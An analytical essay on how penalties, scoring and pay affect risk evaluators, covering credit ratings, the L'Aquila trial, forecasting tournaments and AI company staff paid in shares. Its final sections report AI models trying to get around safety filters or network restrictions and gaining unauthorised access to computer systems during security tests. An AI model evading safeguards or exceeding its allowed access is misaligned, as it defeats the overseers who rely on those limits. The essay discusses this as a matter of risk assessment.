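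Other comparisons are more favourable to the Act. Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which issuers pay, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. After the Act, S&P gave lower ratings than Egan-Jones, especially to the firms that could bring an agency the most revenue, but it also had fewer large rating changes and reversals, according to *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal* (Mike Ilitch School of Business). This is roughly what we would expect if a penalty for missed dangers had offset the temptation to please lucrative customers.

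Ratings did not fall everywhere. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (Johnson, Abbas and LaFontant, 2018) found that S&P rated the bonds of American states higher after the Act, with fewer downgrades and no sign of lost accuracy. But the Act also required agencies to use each rating consistently for all types of debt. Local governments had defaulted much less often than companies with similar ratings, so this requirement alone could have raised their ratings. States also default so rarely that even a very cautious rater might see no reason to warn.

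It is unclear how much the expected penalty rose. Guo found only a handful of complaints against rating agencies under the relevant securities law in the five years after the Act, and no federal trial court decisions on such class actions. One possible reason is that the agencies had added general promises of compliance to their codes of conduct, which made it harder for investors to allege recklessness. However, raters in 2010 could not have known that so few people would sue, and agencies still faced some large penalties in other kinds of cases. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle federal and state cases over its ratings of mortgage securities and similar products.

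It seems fairly likely that agencies became stricter with companies after the crisis, but much less certain that they became less accurate. The Act applied to all the agencies at once, soon after a severe crisis, so these studies cannot isolate its effect the way a randomised experiment like Gujarat's could.

### The L'Aquila trial

Small earthquakes shook the region around the Italian city of L'Aquila for months before April 2009. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, a local amateur claimed to have evidence that a large one was coming, and residents became increasingly alarmed even though geologists dismissed his method as unsound. His statements led the head of Italy's civil protection department to call a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, which advises the government on natural and nuclear hazards.

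The commission met in L'Aquila on 31 March. It usually met in private, but local officials attended this meeting, and some of the scientists spoke to the media before and after it, according to *Verdict Overturned for Italian Geoscientists Convicted of Manslaughter* (2014). One idea under discussion was that the small tremors were discharging energy, which would make a large earthquake less likely. According to the prosecutor's account in *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, one scientist, Franco Barberi, asked the other experts during the meeting what they thought of this idea, and none of them replied.

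Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people and displaced 65,000. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter. It sentenced each of them to six years in prison and ordered them to pay survivors more than €9 million in damages, according to News Sniffer's *L’Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal*.

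The court found the seven guilty of negligently downplaying the risk, according to Mackinnon (2014), *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*. Many people instead understood the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which no seismologist can do, and Mackinnon's article opens with that description. Prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the danger inadequately and falsely reassuring the public, according to the earth science magazine Eos. The case concerned 29 of the deaths. The prosecution argued that residents had died because the reassurance persuaded them to stay in their homes when the earthquake began, according to Physics Today's *Italian court clears seismologists of manslaughter charges* (2014).

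In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists. The judges held that nobody could fault them for finding no reason to think the tremors had increased the risk of a major earthquake, although many other seismologists say such tremors sometimes do. The judges upheld only De Bernardinis's conviction and cut his sentence to two years. INGV's *Verdict of the supreme court* records that Italy's highest court confirmed the scientists' acquittal in November 2015. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, which concerned comments he had made.

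Like the Dodd-Frank Act, the trial judged the quality of an assessment but depended on a bad outcome. Without the earthquake, the same meeting and public statements would hardly have led to a prosecution. Beforehand, the commission was under pressure to reassure the public, because it met in response to a man who was frightening people.

The trial is weaker evidence than the rating studies of how experts behave after a penalty. Scientists around the world condemned the convictions, so they clearly saw a threat, but their protests don't show whether experts later changed their advice. The six scientists' convictions also stood for only about two years before a court overturned them. A proper test would compare the commission's advice during similar tremors before and after 2012, and allow for the earthquake itself, which could have made experts more cautious even without a trial.

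In the final verdicts, the official who reassured the public remained convicted, while the scientists who had not objected to the energy theory were acquitted. Instead of becoming more cautious, a scientist might reasonably conclude that it is safest to give technical advice in private and let others speak to the public. AI evaluators face a similar choice when a developer summarises their findings too optimistically. Penalising only the developer gives the evaluators no reason to correct the summary.

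### How a one-sided penalty weakens warnings

A heavier penalty for missed dangers lowers an expert's warning threshold, which is how likely the expert must think a danger is before warning of it. The expert then warns more often, and each warning is weaker evidence of danger.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated evaluator assesses 1,000 systems. They put the chance of danger at 1% for 900 systems, 20% for 80 and 60% for 20. On average, 9 + 16 + 12 = 37 systems are dangerous. The evaluator's penalty for a false alarm is 1, and they don't risk losing a client.

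| Penalty for a missed danger | Evaluator warns if belief exceeds | Warnings | Share of warnings that are right | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 60% | 25 |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 28% | 9 |
| 199 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 3.7% | 0 |

In the last row, the evaluator warns about every system. A reader learns nothing from a warning, because 3.7% of the systems with warnings are dangerous, the same share as among all systems. The evaluator still knows which 20 systems are the most worrying, but readers can't identify them from the warnings.

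The economist Stephen Morris analysed a similar problem in 2001. In his example, as Dimitrov and colleagues summarise it, a social scientist who fears seeming racist recommends affirmative action whatever they believe about its merits. The policy maker they advise knows this and so learns nothing from the recommendation.

As warnings become less informative, reassurances become more informative. In the first row of the table, 2.6% of the systems that received no warning are dangerous, compared with 1% in the second. Credit ratings may show the same effect. After the Dodd-Frank Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before upgrading a company, according to *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies’ Reliance* (2022). Upgrades became less likely to be followed by a reversal or default, while decisions to downgrade changed little. So even if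 the Act made warnings less informative, users of ratings got more reliable upgrades.

### When extra false alarms are worth their cost

Someone worried about catastrophes could accept all of this and still want a heavy penalty. In the table, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 produces 64 more false alarms and catches 16 more dangers. If people act on every warning, and acting prevents the harm, this is worthwhile if a missed danger harms society more than four times as much as a false alarm. Warning about all 1,000 systems adds another 891 false alarms and catches the last 9 dangers, which is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than 99 times as much harm, a ratio that doesn't seem unreasonable for a catastrophe.

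I think this reply is right about the move from 20 warnings to 100, but much weaker about warning every time. Readers who see that fewer than 4% of warnings are right may stop acting on them, and then all 37 dangers go unaddressed, more than the evaluator missed under the lightest penalty. If readers keep acting on every warning, a regulator could require the same precautions for every system and save the cost of the evaluations.

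The harm done by a false alarm also depends on how people respond to it. Emptying a city for every series of small tremors would be ruinous, while telling people in fragile buildings how to prepare would cause little disruption. In credit markets the harm can be substantial. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. Arthur and Rabarison attribute this to the companies' fear of further downgrades. A false alarm about an AI system might lead to an extra week of testing or a cancelled release, and a penalty for missed dangers that suits the first case could be far too heavy for the second.

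Asking evaluators for probabilities instead of bare warnings would convey more of what they know, but a one-sided penalty distorts probabilities too. Suppose a liability rule for AI auditors used the Brier score but applied it only when harm occurred. An evaluator who believes the chance of harm is p and reports r would expect a penalty of p(1 − r)², which is smallest when r is 1, so they would do best to report that every system is certain to cause harm.

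## Forecasters who are scored or must explain themselves

A penalty that applies only when harm occurs encourages evaluators to predict disaster. Scoring every forecast, including those about harms that never happen, removes that distortion. An organisation could also ignore outcomes and ask evaluators to explain their reasoning. Psychologists have studied both approaches since at least the 1980s. Most participants in their experiments had no client to please, so the results mainly show how accountability affects thinking. In studies of auditors and credit raters, that effect is hard to separate from the effect of money.

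### Having to explain a judgement

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people how a real test-taker had answered 16 items of a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 16 others. One group made their predictions anonymously. A second learned at the outset that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third learned this only after seeing the test-taker's answers. The second group predicted more accurately than the other two, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.

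The group told late had the same evidence and the same duty to explain, so the difference probably arose while people were forming a first impression. People who expect questions can look for objections as they read, but if they learn about the questions after forming a view, they may only look for ways to defend it. So an AI evaluator should benefit more from knowing before testing starts that outsiders will question the report than from finding out after drafting it.

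Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research up to that point and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly demanding conditions. People must learn of it before they form an opinion, and the audience should:

- hold views that they don't know;
- care about accuracy;
- care more about how they reason than about which answer they give;
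- be reasonably well informed;
- have a legitimate reason for asking.

When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest response is to say it. People who have already committed to a position tend to put their effort into defending it. Either response can make a report longer and more confident without improving its judgement. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability almost always influences how people decide, but not always for the better.

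AI evaluators meet only some of these conditions. Developers are well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask about the results, but an evaluator usually knows which answer the developer would prefer. Colleagues can also put pressure on evaluators. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals, describes how managers who must justify their answers can fall back on the kind of reasoning their department favours, such as quantitative analysis in research departments and personal judgement in creative ones.

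Some experiments found little or no benefit from accountability. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio tested 112 people and found that accountability improved their confidence under certain conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Another experiment's result is in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

### Why laboratory studies favoured process accountability

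In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates had people judge the attitudes of others. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their judgements, while others could earn a bonus for good results. The interview group gave better-calibrated probabilities, according to Patil, Vieider and Tetlock's *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (2014).

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates argued that a demand for results gives people no guidance on how to achieve them, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. Such a demand may also cause so much stress that people think less flexibly. Someone who answers only for their method knows they will be safe if they use a defensible one.

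Patil and colleagues doubt that the results of such experiments apply to real organisations. People in the process groups usually didn't know what the interviewer would count as good reasoning, so they had to consider many possible objections. Employees often know which procedure will satisfy their manager and can follow it without much thought. The process groups also expected to meet someone interested in their reasoning, while the outcome groups often got only a cash bonus. That may have made the outcome groups feel less respected, which could explain some of the difference.

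The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently improved judgement in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones, where people have to consider a pattern of clues as a whole. Many AI risk judgements seem closer to the complex tasks. For example, the danger from a model's hacking skills depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, so an evaluator can't simply add up separate scores.

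### A ten-month forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, which ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 forecasters could each answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

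Everyone took a 90-minute online course in forecasting. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before and to review their own mistakes. The researchers then assigned people at random to work alone or in a team, and to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome: forecasters answered only for accuracy. They received a score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month.
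- Process: forecasters received a monthly score for their method. Half of it came from habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning.
- Hybrid: forecasters received both scores, with equal weight.

The process group also learned how events turned out, but its members knew that a wrong forecast would not count against them.

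| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Hybrid | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

The researchers' Brier score adds the squared errors for all possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question it is twice as large as the version given earlier. If every question had been yes-or-no, a forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of about 63% would score 0.277, and one who always gave it about 59% would score 0.330. The advantage of outcome accountability was therefore modest, though too large to put down to chance.

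The advantage was smaller for individuals than for the averaged forecasts. The typical gap between individuals was 0.018, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers used the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. This fits the researchers' explanation that people who are accountable for results try different strategies and gradually learn which ones work.

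In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. This may be because a habit such as adding links is a weaker sign of careful work once it earns points. The researchers limited this problem by not telling people exactly which habits counted, whereas AI evaluators who work to a published checklist know what counts.

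Dropouts could have affected the comparison. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group and 78% of the process group stayed to the end. It is unclear which group this difference would have favoured.

There is weaker evidence that any accountability is better than none. Forecasters without accountability scored worse (0.411) than a similar group accountable for outcomes (0.282). But the researchers acknowledge that the people in the two groups were not well matched, and the forecasters without accountability also had no training or feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did about as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback might well explain it.

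The tournament's results qualify the earlier preference for process accountability because the tournament gave people time to learn. Most earlier experiments lasted one session and used stable tasks, for which the experimenters knew the right answers and could specify a good method in advance. People held accountable for results in such a session are under pressure but have almost no chance to discover what works. Chang and colleagues accept that process accountability may still be best where standard methods reliably produce good results, and they leave open whether their result would hold if people had fewer chances to learn from feedback.

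An AI evaluator who predicts next quarter's test scores or security incidents could learn from feedback in much the same way as the tournament's forecasters did. An evaluator who predicts catastrophes over several decades may get no feedback in a whole career, so the tournament gives little reason to expect outcome accountability to work better for those predictions.

It also provides some evidence on how explanations affect readers. Other forecasters who read a justification from the process group changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the justification. The hybrid group came close to the best result on both accuracy and persuasiveness, which makes it the most attractive model for evaluators whose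 reports other people must act on. But the outcome group made the best forecasts despite being the least persuasive, so readers shouldn't take a persuasive risk report as a sign that its conclusion is right.

### Intelligence agencies blamed for both errors

Few organisations score their experts regularly, and many blame them after a conspicuous failure. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for warning of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this pattern "accountability ping-pong", in which an agency lowers its threshold for warnings after a missed danger, leading to more false alarms. It then raises the threshold to restore its reputation, and becomes more likely to miss the next danger.

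Their analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates an expert's threshold for issuing a warning from their ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Suppose AI evaluators give each system a single score based on the evidence and issue a warning whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Scores average 0 for safe systems and 1 for dangerous ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

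| Average for dangerous systems | Warning threshold | Dangers caught | Safe systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to −0.5 catches three times as many dangers but flags about ten times as many safe systems. In the last two rows, better tests or analysis have moved the two averages further apart, so evaluators can catch many more dangers without raising more false alarms. Blame for the latest error tends to change only the threshold. That can help if the threshold was badly wrong, as it arguably was for credit ratings before 2008, but it does not make anyone better at recognising danger.

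Pressure from critics may even make forecasts worse. Tetlock and Mellers expect agencies under such pressure to build up bureaucracy that looks responsible but achieves little, and to obscure their record so that critics have less to attack. Vague reports are hard to prove wrong. An evaluator's rating of "low" risk, for example, is much harder to score than "2% by the end of next year".

As a remedy, they propose measuring accuracy over many forecasts and keeping probabilities separate from values. Analysts would estimate how likely a danger is, and policy makers would decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing a real danger. People with opposing views would also agree in advance on tests that could change their minds.

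*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes several difficulties with scoring. People can raise their average by adding easy questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day, where predicting no rain is nearly always right. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An analyst who exaggerated a threat can say that they made the right mistake, because underestimating an enemy is worse than overestimating one. This defence confuses the probability of a threat with the threshold for acting on it, and it is hard to answer unless the analyst stated the two separately.

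Luck makes payment by results less attractive to the people who would receive it. In the simple economic model that Tetlock and Mellers use, an analyst's pay is

w = s + by, with y = a + e,

where s is a fixed salary, b is the bonus rate, y is the measured result, a is effort and e is luck. The more the result depends on luck, the more a cautious analyst will prefer a fixed salary (b = 0). Whether a rare catastrophe happens during an evaluator's contract is almost entirely luck from the evaluator's point of view, so a bonus that depended on it would attract people who like to gamble or who don't expect to pay if they lose.

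### Experts and superforecasters on AI risk

Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that applied these ideas to human extinction. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), it brought together 80 experts, including specialists in AI, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their figures. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve fairly soon, but for later questions they had to reward participants for how well they predicted one another's forecasts.

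The median estimates for AI were far apart:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

Months of discussion did little to close the gap. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2100 unless a disaster happens first, so the obvious test was to compare accuracy on the short-term questions.

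Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems then achieved by the middle of 2025:

| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
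| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 9% chance will sometimes happen. A year of unusually fast progress would also raise all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises. Still, every error was in the same direction, and the superforecasters were further off each time.

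The AI experts were about as accurate as the other group across all the short-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and energy. People who forecast the short term well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than people who forecast it badly. These results therefore do not show that the AI experts' higher risk estimates are more trustworthy.

Because of this lack of correlation, the tournament couldn't settle the disagreement by showing that one side had the better forecasters. Short-term skill may still be useful for judging catastrophes. A few dozen questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak relationship. The short-term questions were also about different things from the catastrophe questions, so someone could predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether a highly capable system would harm people.

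In 2026 the Institute again found signs in recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If so, any danger from advanced AI would probably arrive sooner than these experts expect, although this is weaker evidence about how likely the danger is. Others can detect such a mistake because the experts gave figures to compare with events.

### Scoring forecasts of very rare events

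Scoring gives evaluators little incentive to report small risks accurately, and extinction is an extreme case. Under the Brier score, an evaluator who reports zero for a disaster of probability p has an expected penalty only p² higher than if they had reported p. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, the difference is one in a million on a scale where the worst score is 1, so even a small benefit from the developer could outweigh it.

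The logarithmic score penalizes such reports much more heavily. It equals −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. It is also a proper scoring rule. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a thousand scores 6.9, one who gave it one in a million scores 13.8, and one who gave it zero probability scores infinity.

The table shows how much worse an evaluator whose true belief is one in a thousand expects to score by reporting a different probability. The two scores use different units, so the useful comparison is down each column.

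| Reported risk | Extra expected loss, Brier score | Extra expected loss, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0059 |
| Zero | 0.0000010 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score suits small risks better than the Brier score because it sharply distinguishes one in 10,000 from zero, which the Brier score hardly does. But its penalty is infinite if an event forecast at zero happens. An infinite penalty can't be enforced, and a cap on the loss brings the original problem back. With a cap of 5, for example, an evaluator who thinks a disaster has probability p expects to lose 5p by reporting zero, because they lose 5 only if the disaster happens. If p is below about 1.8%, they would expect to lose more by reporting it honestly, so the cap encourages them to round the risk down to zero.

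Until a rare disaster happens, an evaluator who always reports zero risk scores better under either rule than one who honestly reports a small risk. If evaluators judged 16,000 independent systems, each with a one in a thousand risk, we would expect about 16 disasters, and an honest evaluator would have roughly a 98% chance of a better Brier score than one who always reported zero. AI evaluators will never get that much practice at judging catastrophes.

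Scoring works better for more common events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an AI system gaining access to a computer it was not supposed to use, but it is hard to know which of these events matter. The 2022 tournament is a reason for caution, because participants' accuracy on its short-term questions did not help the organisers judge whose long-term estimates to trust.

### Rewarding forecasts of other people's forecasts

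*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts on questions that may never resolve. The organisers split capable forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Members of each group predict the other group's median forecast, and the organisers pay them according to how close they come. A forecaster who thinks the other group is competent and trying to find the right answer should try to find it too, since the other group's median is likely to be close to it.

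Forecasters can then be paid within days, even for a question about the year 2100. In tests on questions that did resolve, the method produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by an ordinary scoring rule. This is encouraging, but questions that resolve soon are the ones on which two groups have the best reasons to converge on the truth. On a question with little evidence, they might converge on a figure from a famous book or on whatever sounds respectable.

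Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both groups share. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but nearly everyone in both groups believes it is 1%. Members who report 1% get a perfect score. A member who has seen evidence for the higher figure and reports 10% is penalised by the squared distance from the other group's median, (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. That member would score better by reporting 1%, even though 10% is correct and would be more useful to report.

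Both groups in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to the AI results of 2025, so shared error is a real concern. Shared error could be worse among AI evaluators, who belong to a small field and often rely on similar tests. Groups with different training and sources of evidence would help, but only if their members didn't expect the other group to ignore their knowledge.

### Bets on extinction

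A bet normally gives both sides a reason to be honest about their beliefs. This doesn't work for an ordinary bet on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect the winnings if extinction happened. Even someone who was certain of extinction would have no financial reason to bet on it.

Early payment solves part of this problem. The person who doubts the danger pays immediately, and the person who fears it pays back a larger sum if humanity survives. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by 1 January 2030.

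If we ignore interest, accepting X now and repaying Y on survival is worthwhile for someone who believes the probability of extinction is q when

(1 − q)Y < X, or q > 1 − X/Y.

For $100 and $200 the threshold is 50%. But money now is worth more than the same amount in 13 years. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 2% above inflation, a $100 loan would grow to a debt of about $129 by 2030, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. If he could borrow only at 5.5% above inflation, a loan would cost him about as much as the bet, and he could gain from accepting the bet even if he saw almost no danger. We can therefore infer his beliefs from the terms of the bet only if we also know the interest rate at which he could borrow.

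The doubter also has to trust the person who fears extinction to repay, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. Putting the repayment in a locked account would solve this, but that person then couldn't spend the money while there is still time, which was the point of paying early.

When the probability of extinction is small, these problems hide its effect on the interest rate. A 3% chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100, the AI experts' median, would justify only about 0.04 percentage points of extra interest a year. The superforecasters' 0.38% would justify about 0.005. The difference between the two is far too small to notice beside ordinary doubts about whether a borrower will repay a loan over 78 years.

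## Company staff who judge their own employer's models

Employees who judge the risks of their own company's AI models usually have a large financial stake in its success, because it pays them partly in shares. If they persuade the company to cancel a release, their shares may lose value, and they will have disrupted their managers' plans. But they also see more evidence than anyone outside the company, and they can stop a dangerous model before the public has heard of it.

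### Who makes the judgement and what it can stop

Anthropic's staff test a model at several stages of training, then decide whether it has crossed any danger threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company publishes a system card with each model and, less often, a risk report that covers all its models.

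Outsiders can sometimes see who made a judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assesses whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, lists its authors and the two colleagues who reviewed it. But Anthropic published the risk grade for Claude Opus 5 in the company's name.

OpenAI put its safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Its leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI says brings in fresh perspectives. Rotation may also make it harder to hold anyone responsible, since a leader may have moved on before a judgement made under them proves wrong. Two successive heads of the team that assessed catastrophic risks had already left that job within a year of each other.

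A worrying result doesn't necessarily delay a release. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, but released it with filters and access controls. When such safeguards are in place, the company considers it less important to determine whether a model has crossed the capability threshold.

The staff's first impression of a model also affects how thoroughly they test it. Anthropic's evaluators thought Opus 5 was no more capable in biology than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, so they relied on automated tests and left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants. This saves effort on models that probably add little risk, but it makes a mistaken first impression harder to discover.

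Staff opinion matters more as models become too capable for the existing tests. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous skill at AI research by showing that a model failed certain tasks, but Opus 5 beat the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of them. The company's most significant reason for ruling it out is now that employees used the model in their daily work and did not think it was close to replacing them. They may well be right, but an outsider can't reproduce their impression the way they could rerun a test, and these employees work for the company and usually own part of it.

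### What an evaluator's shares do to the decision

A September 2024 proposal would pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. Nearly everyone at the leading AI companies, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to release, receives a large part of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so evaluators could lose a lot of money by warning that a model is unsafe.

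Suppose an evaluator holds shares worth $2 million, and cancelling a release would reduce the company's value by 5%. Stopping the release costs the evaluator $100,000, whether or not the model is dangerous. But shares would also fall if the company released a dangerous model and it caused a scandal. If that would reduce the company's value by 30%, the evaluator would lose $600,000. An evaluator who cared only about their shares would want to stop the release when

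p × $600,000 > $100,000,

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. The threshold is about 17%.

In general, stopping a release protects the value of an employee's shares, on average, only if the probability of disaster is above a threshold of d/D, where d is the percentage fall in the share price from stopping the release and D is the percentage fall from the disaster. The number of shares cancels out, so someone with $20 million in shares has the same threshold as someone with $2 million, but a stronger financial reason to follow it instead of their conscience.

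| What the warning leads to | Fall in company's value | Loss on $2 million | Threshold if a disaster cuts the value by 30% | Threshold if a disaster ruins the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short delay | 1% | $20,000 | 3.3% | 1% |
| A cancelled release | 5% | $100,000 | 17% | 5% |
| The company gives up its most advanced models | 60% | $1,200,000 | Never | 60% |

An evaluator who owns shares in their employer can lose no more on them than their full value, however many people a disaster might kill. If cancelling a release would cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator who cared only about their shares would never cancel it over a risk of disaster below 5%. This conflict of interest is worst for the largest decisions, such as whether to stop building advanced models altogether.

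Evaluators paid in cash instead of equity would not lose money on shares if a release were stopped or a scandal hit the company. Cash pay would therefore remove one reason to stay silent, but a reason to warn would still have to come from conscience, reputation or some other penalty for missing a danger. Evaluators paid in cash could still lose their jobs.

### Whether a warning should be costly to give

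The strongest argument for letting evaluators keep their shares is that colleagues are more likely to believe a warning from a shareholder. They know that the evaluator will lose money too, so they can infer that the worry is serious. In the example, a self-interested shareholder who asks the company to cancel a release must think the probability of danger is above 17%, while someone with nothing at stake might ask when it is only 2%. Shares also make evaluators ordinary members of the company, so colleagues may be less inclined to dismiss them as outsiders with an agenda.

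One reply is that a company should respond to an evaluator's risk estimate in the same way however much the evaluator has sacrificed. Ideally, it would already have planned what to do at each level of risk. If it listens only to people who have given up a fortune, something is wrong with how it manages risk.

This seems right about how companies should behave, but the objection is about how they actually behave. The disagreement depends mainly on whether evaluators tend to keep quiet or companies tend to ignore them. Shares make evaluators more likely to keep quiet, but may make companies less likely to ignore them. That benefit appears only when someone gives a warning, while the temptation to keep quiet is there every time. Some people who take the objection seriously still favour cash on balance. A warning probably carries less weight outside the company, where many people assume that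 talk of dangerous AI is good for business anyway.

Cost is a smaller obstacle if a company replaces shares with cash only for its risk evaluators. Replacing $600,000 a year in shares for each person would require an extra $600 million a year in cash for 1,000 technical employees, but $18 million for 30 risk evaluators. A harder problem is that senior managers make the final decision and often own far more shares than the evaluators. Even if an evaluator has no conflict of interest and gives an honest warning, the executive who receives it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars by acting on it.

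Pay practice seems to have changed little since 2024, and no leading developer appears to have announced cash-only pay for its risk evaluators. Anthropic's safety staff still receive shares. Some employees have legally pledged part of theirs to charity, and the company adds to such donations. A pledge reduces the personal gain, but an employee who cares about the charity still wants the share price to rise. Some of these employees argue that friends and colleagues bias their judgement far more than shares do. If so, cash-only pay would leave most of the bias in place, though the bias from shares would be one of the easier parts to remove.

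The clearest reform came slightly earlier, in May 2024, when OpenAI stopped making departing staff choose between keeping shares they had already earned and being free to criticise the company, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares. At least one former employee said that refusing to sign the agreement had cost them shares worth several times their family's net worth.

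### What "very low" and "low" commit anyone to

Evaluators can also protect themselves by how they phrase their conclusions. Anthropic (2025) judged in October that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of its models acting against their developers' intentions in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It used almost the same words about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by April it was calling the risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

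Claude Opus 5 received the same grade in July, mostly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic's staff had already graded as very low. They found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and that its tendencies were no more worrying. Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, but in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they monitored, and apparently just to finish a user's task. Comparing models in this way is reasonable, but any mistake in the first grade carries over to later ones. The full assessment also described the risk as higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic left this qualification out of the summary.

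Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts. On 1 September Anthropic released two more models and graded the risk "low rather than very low", explaining that the incidents had made it more uncertain.

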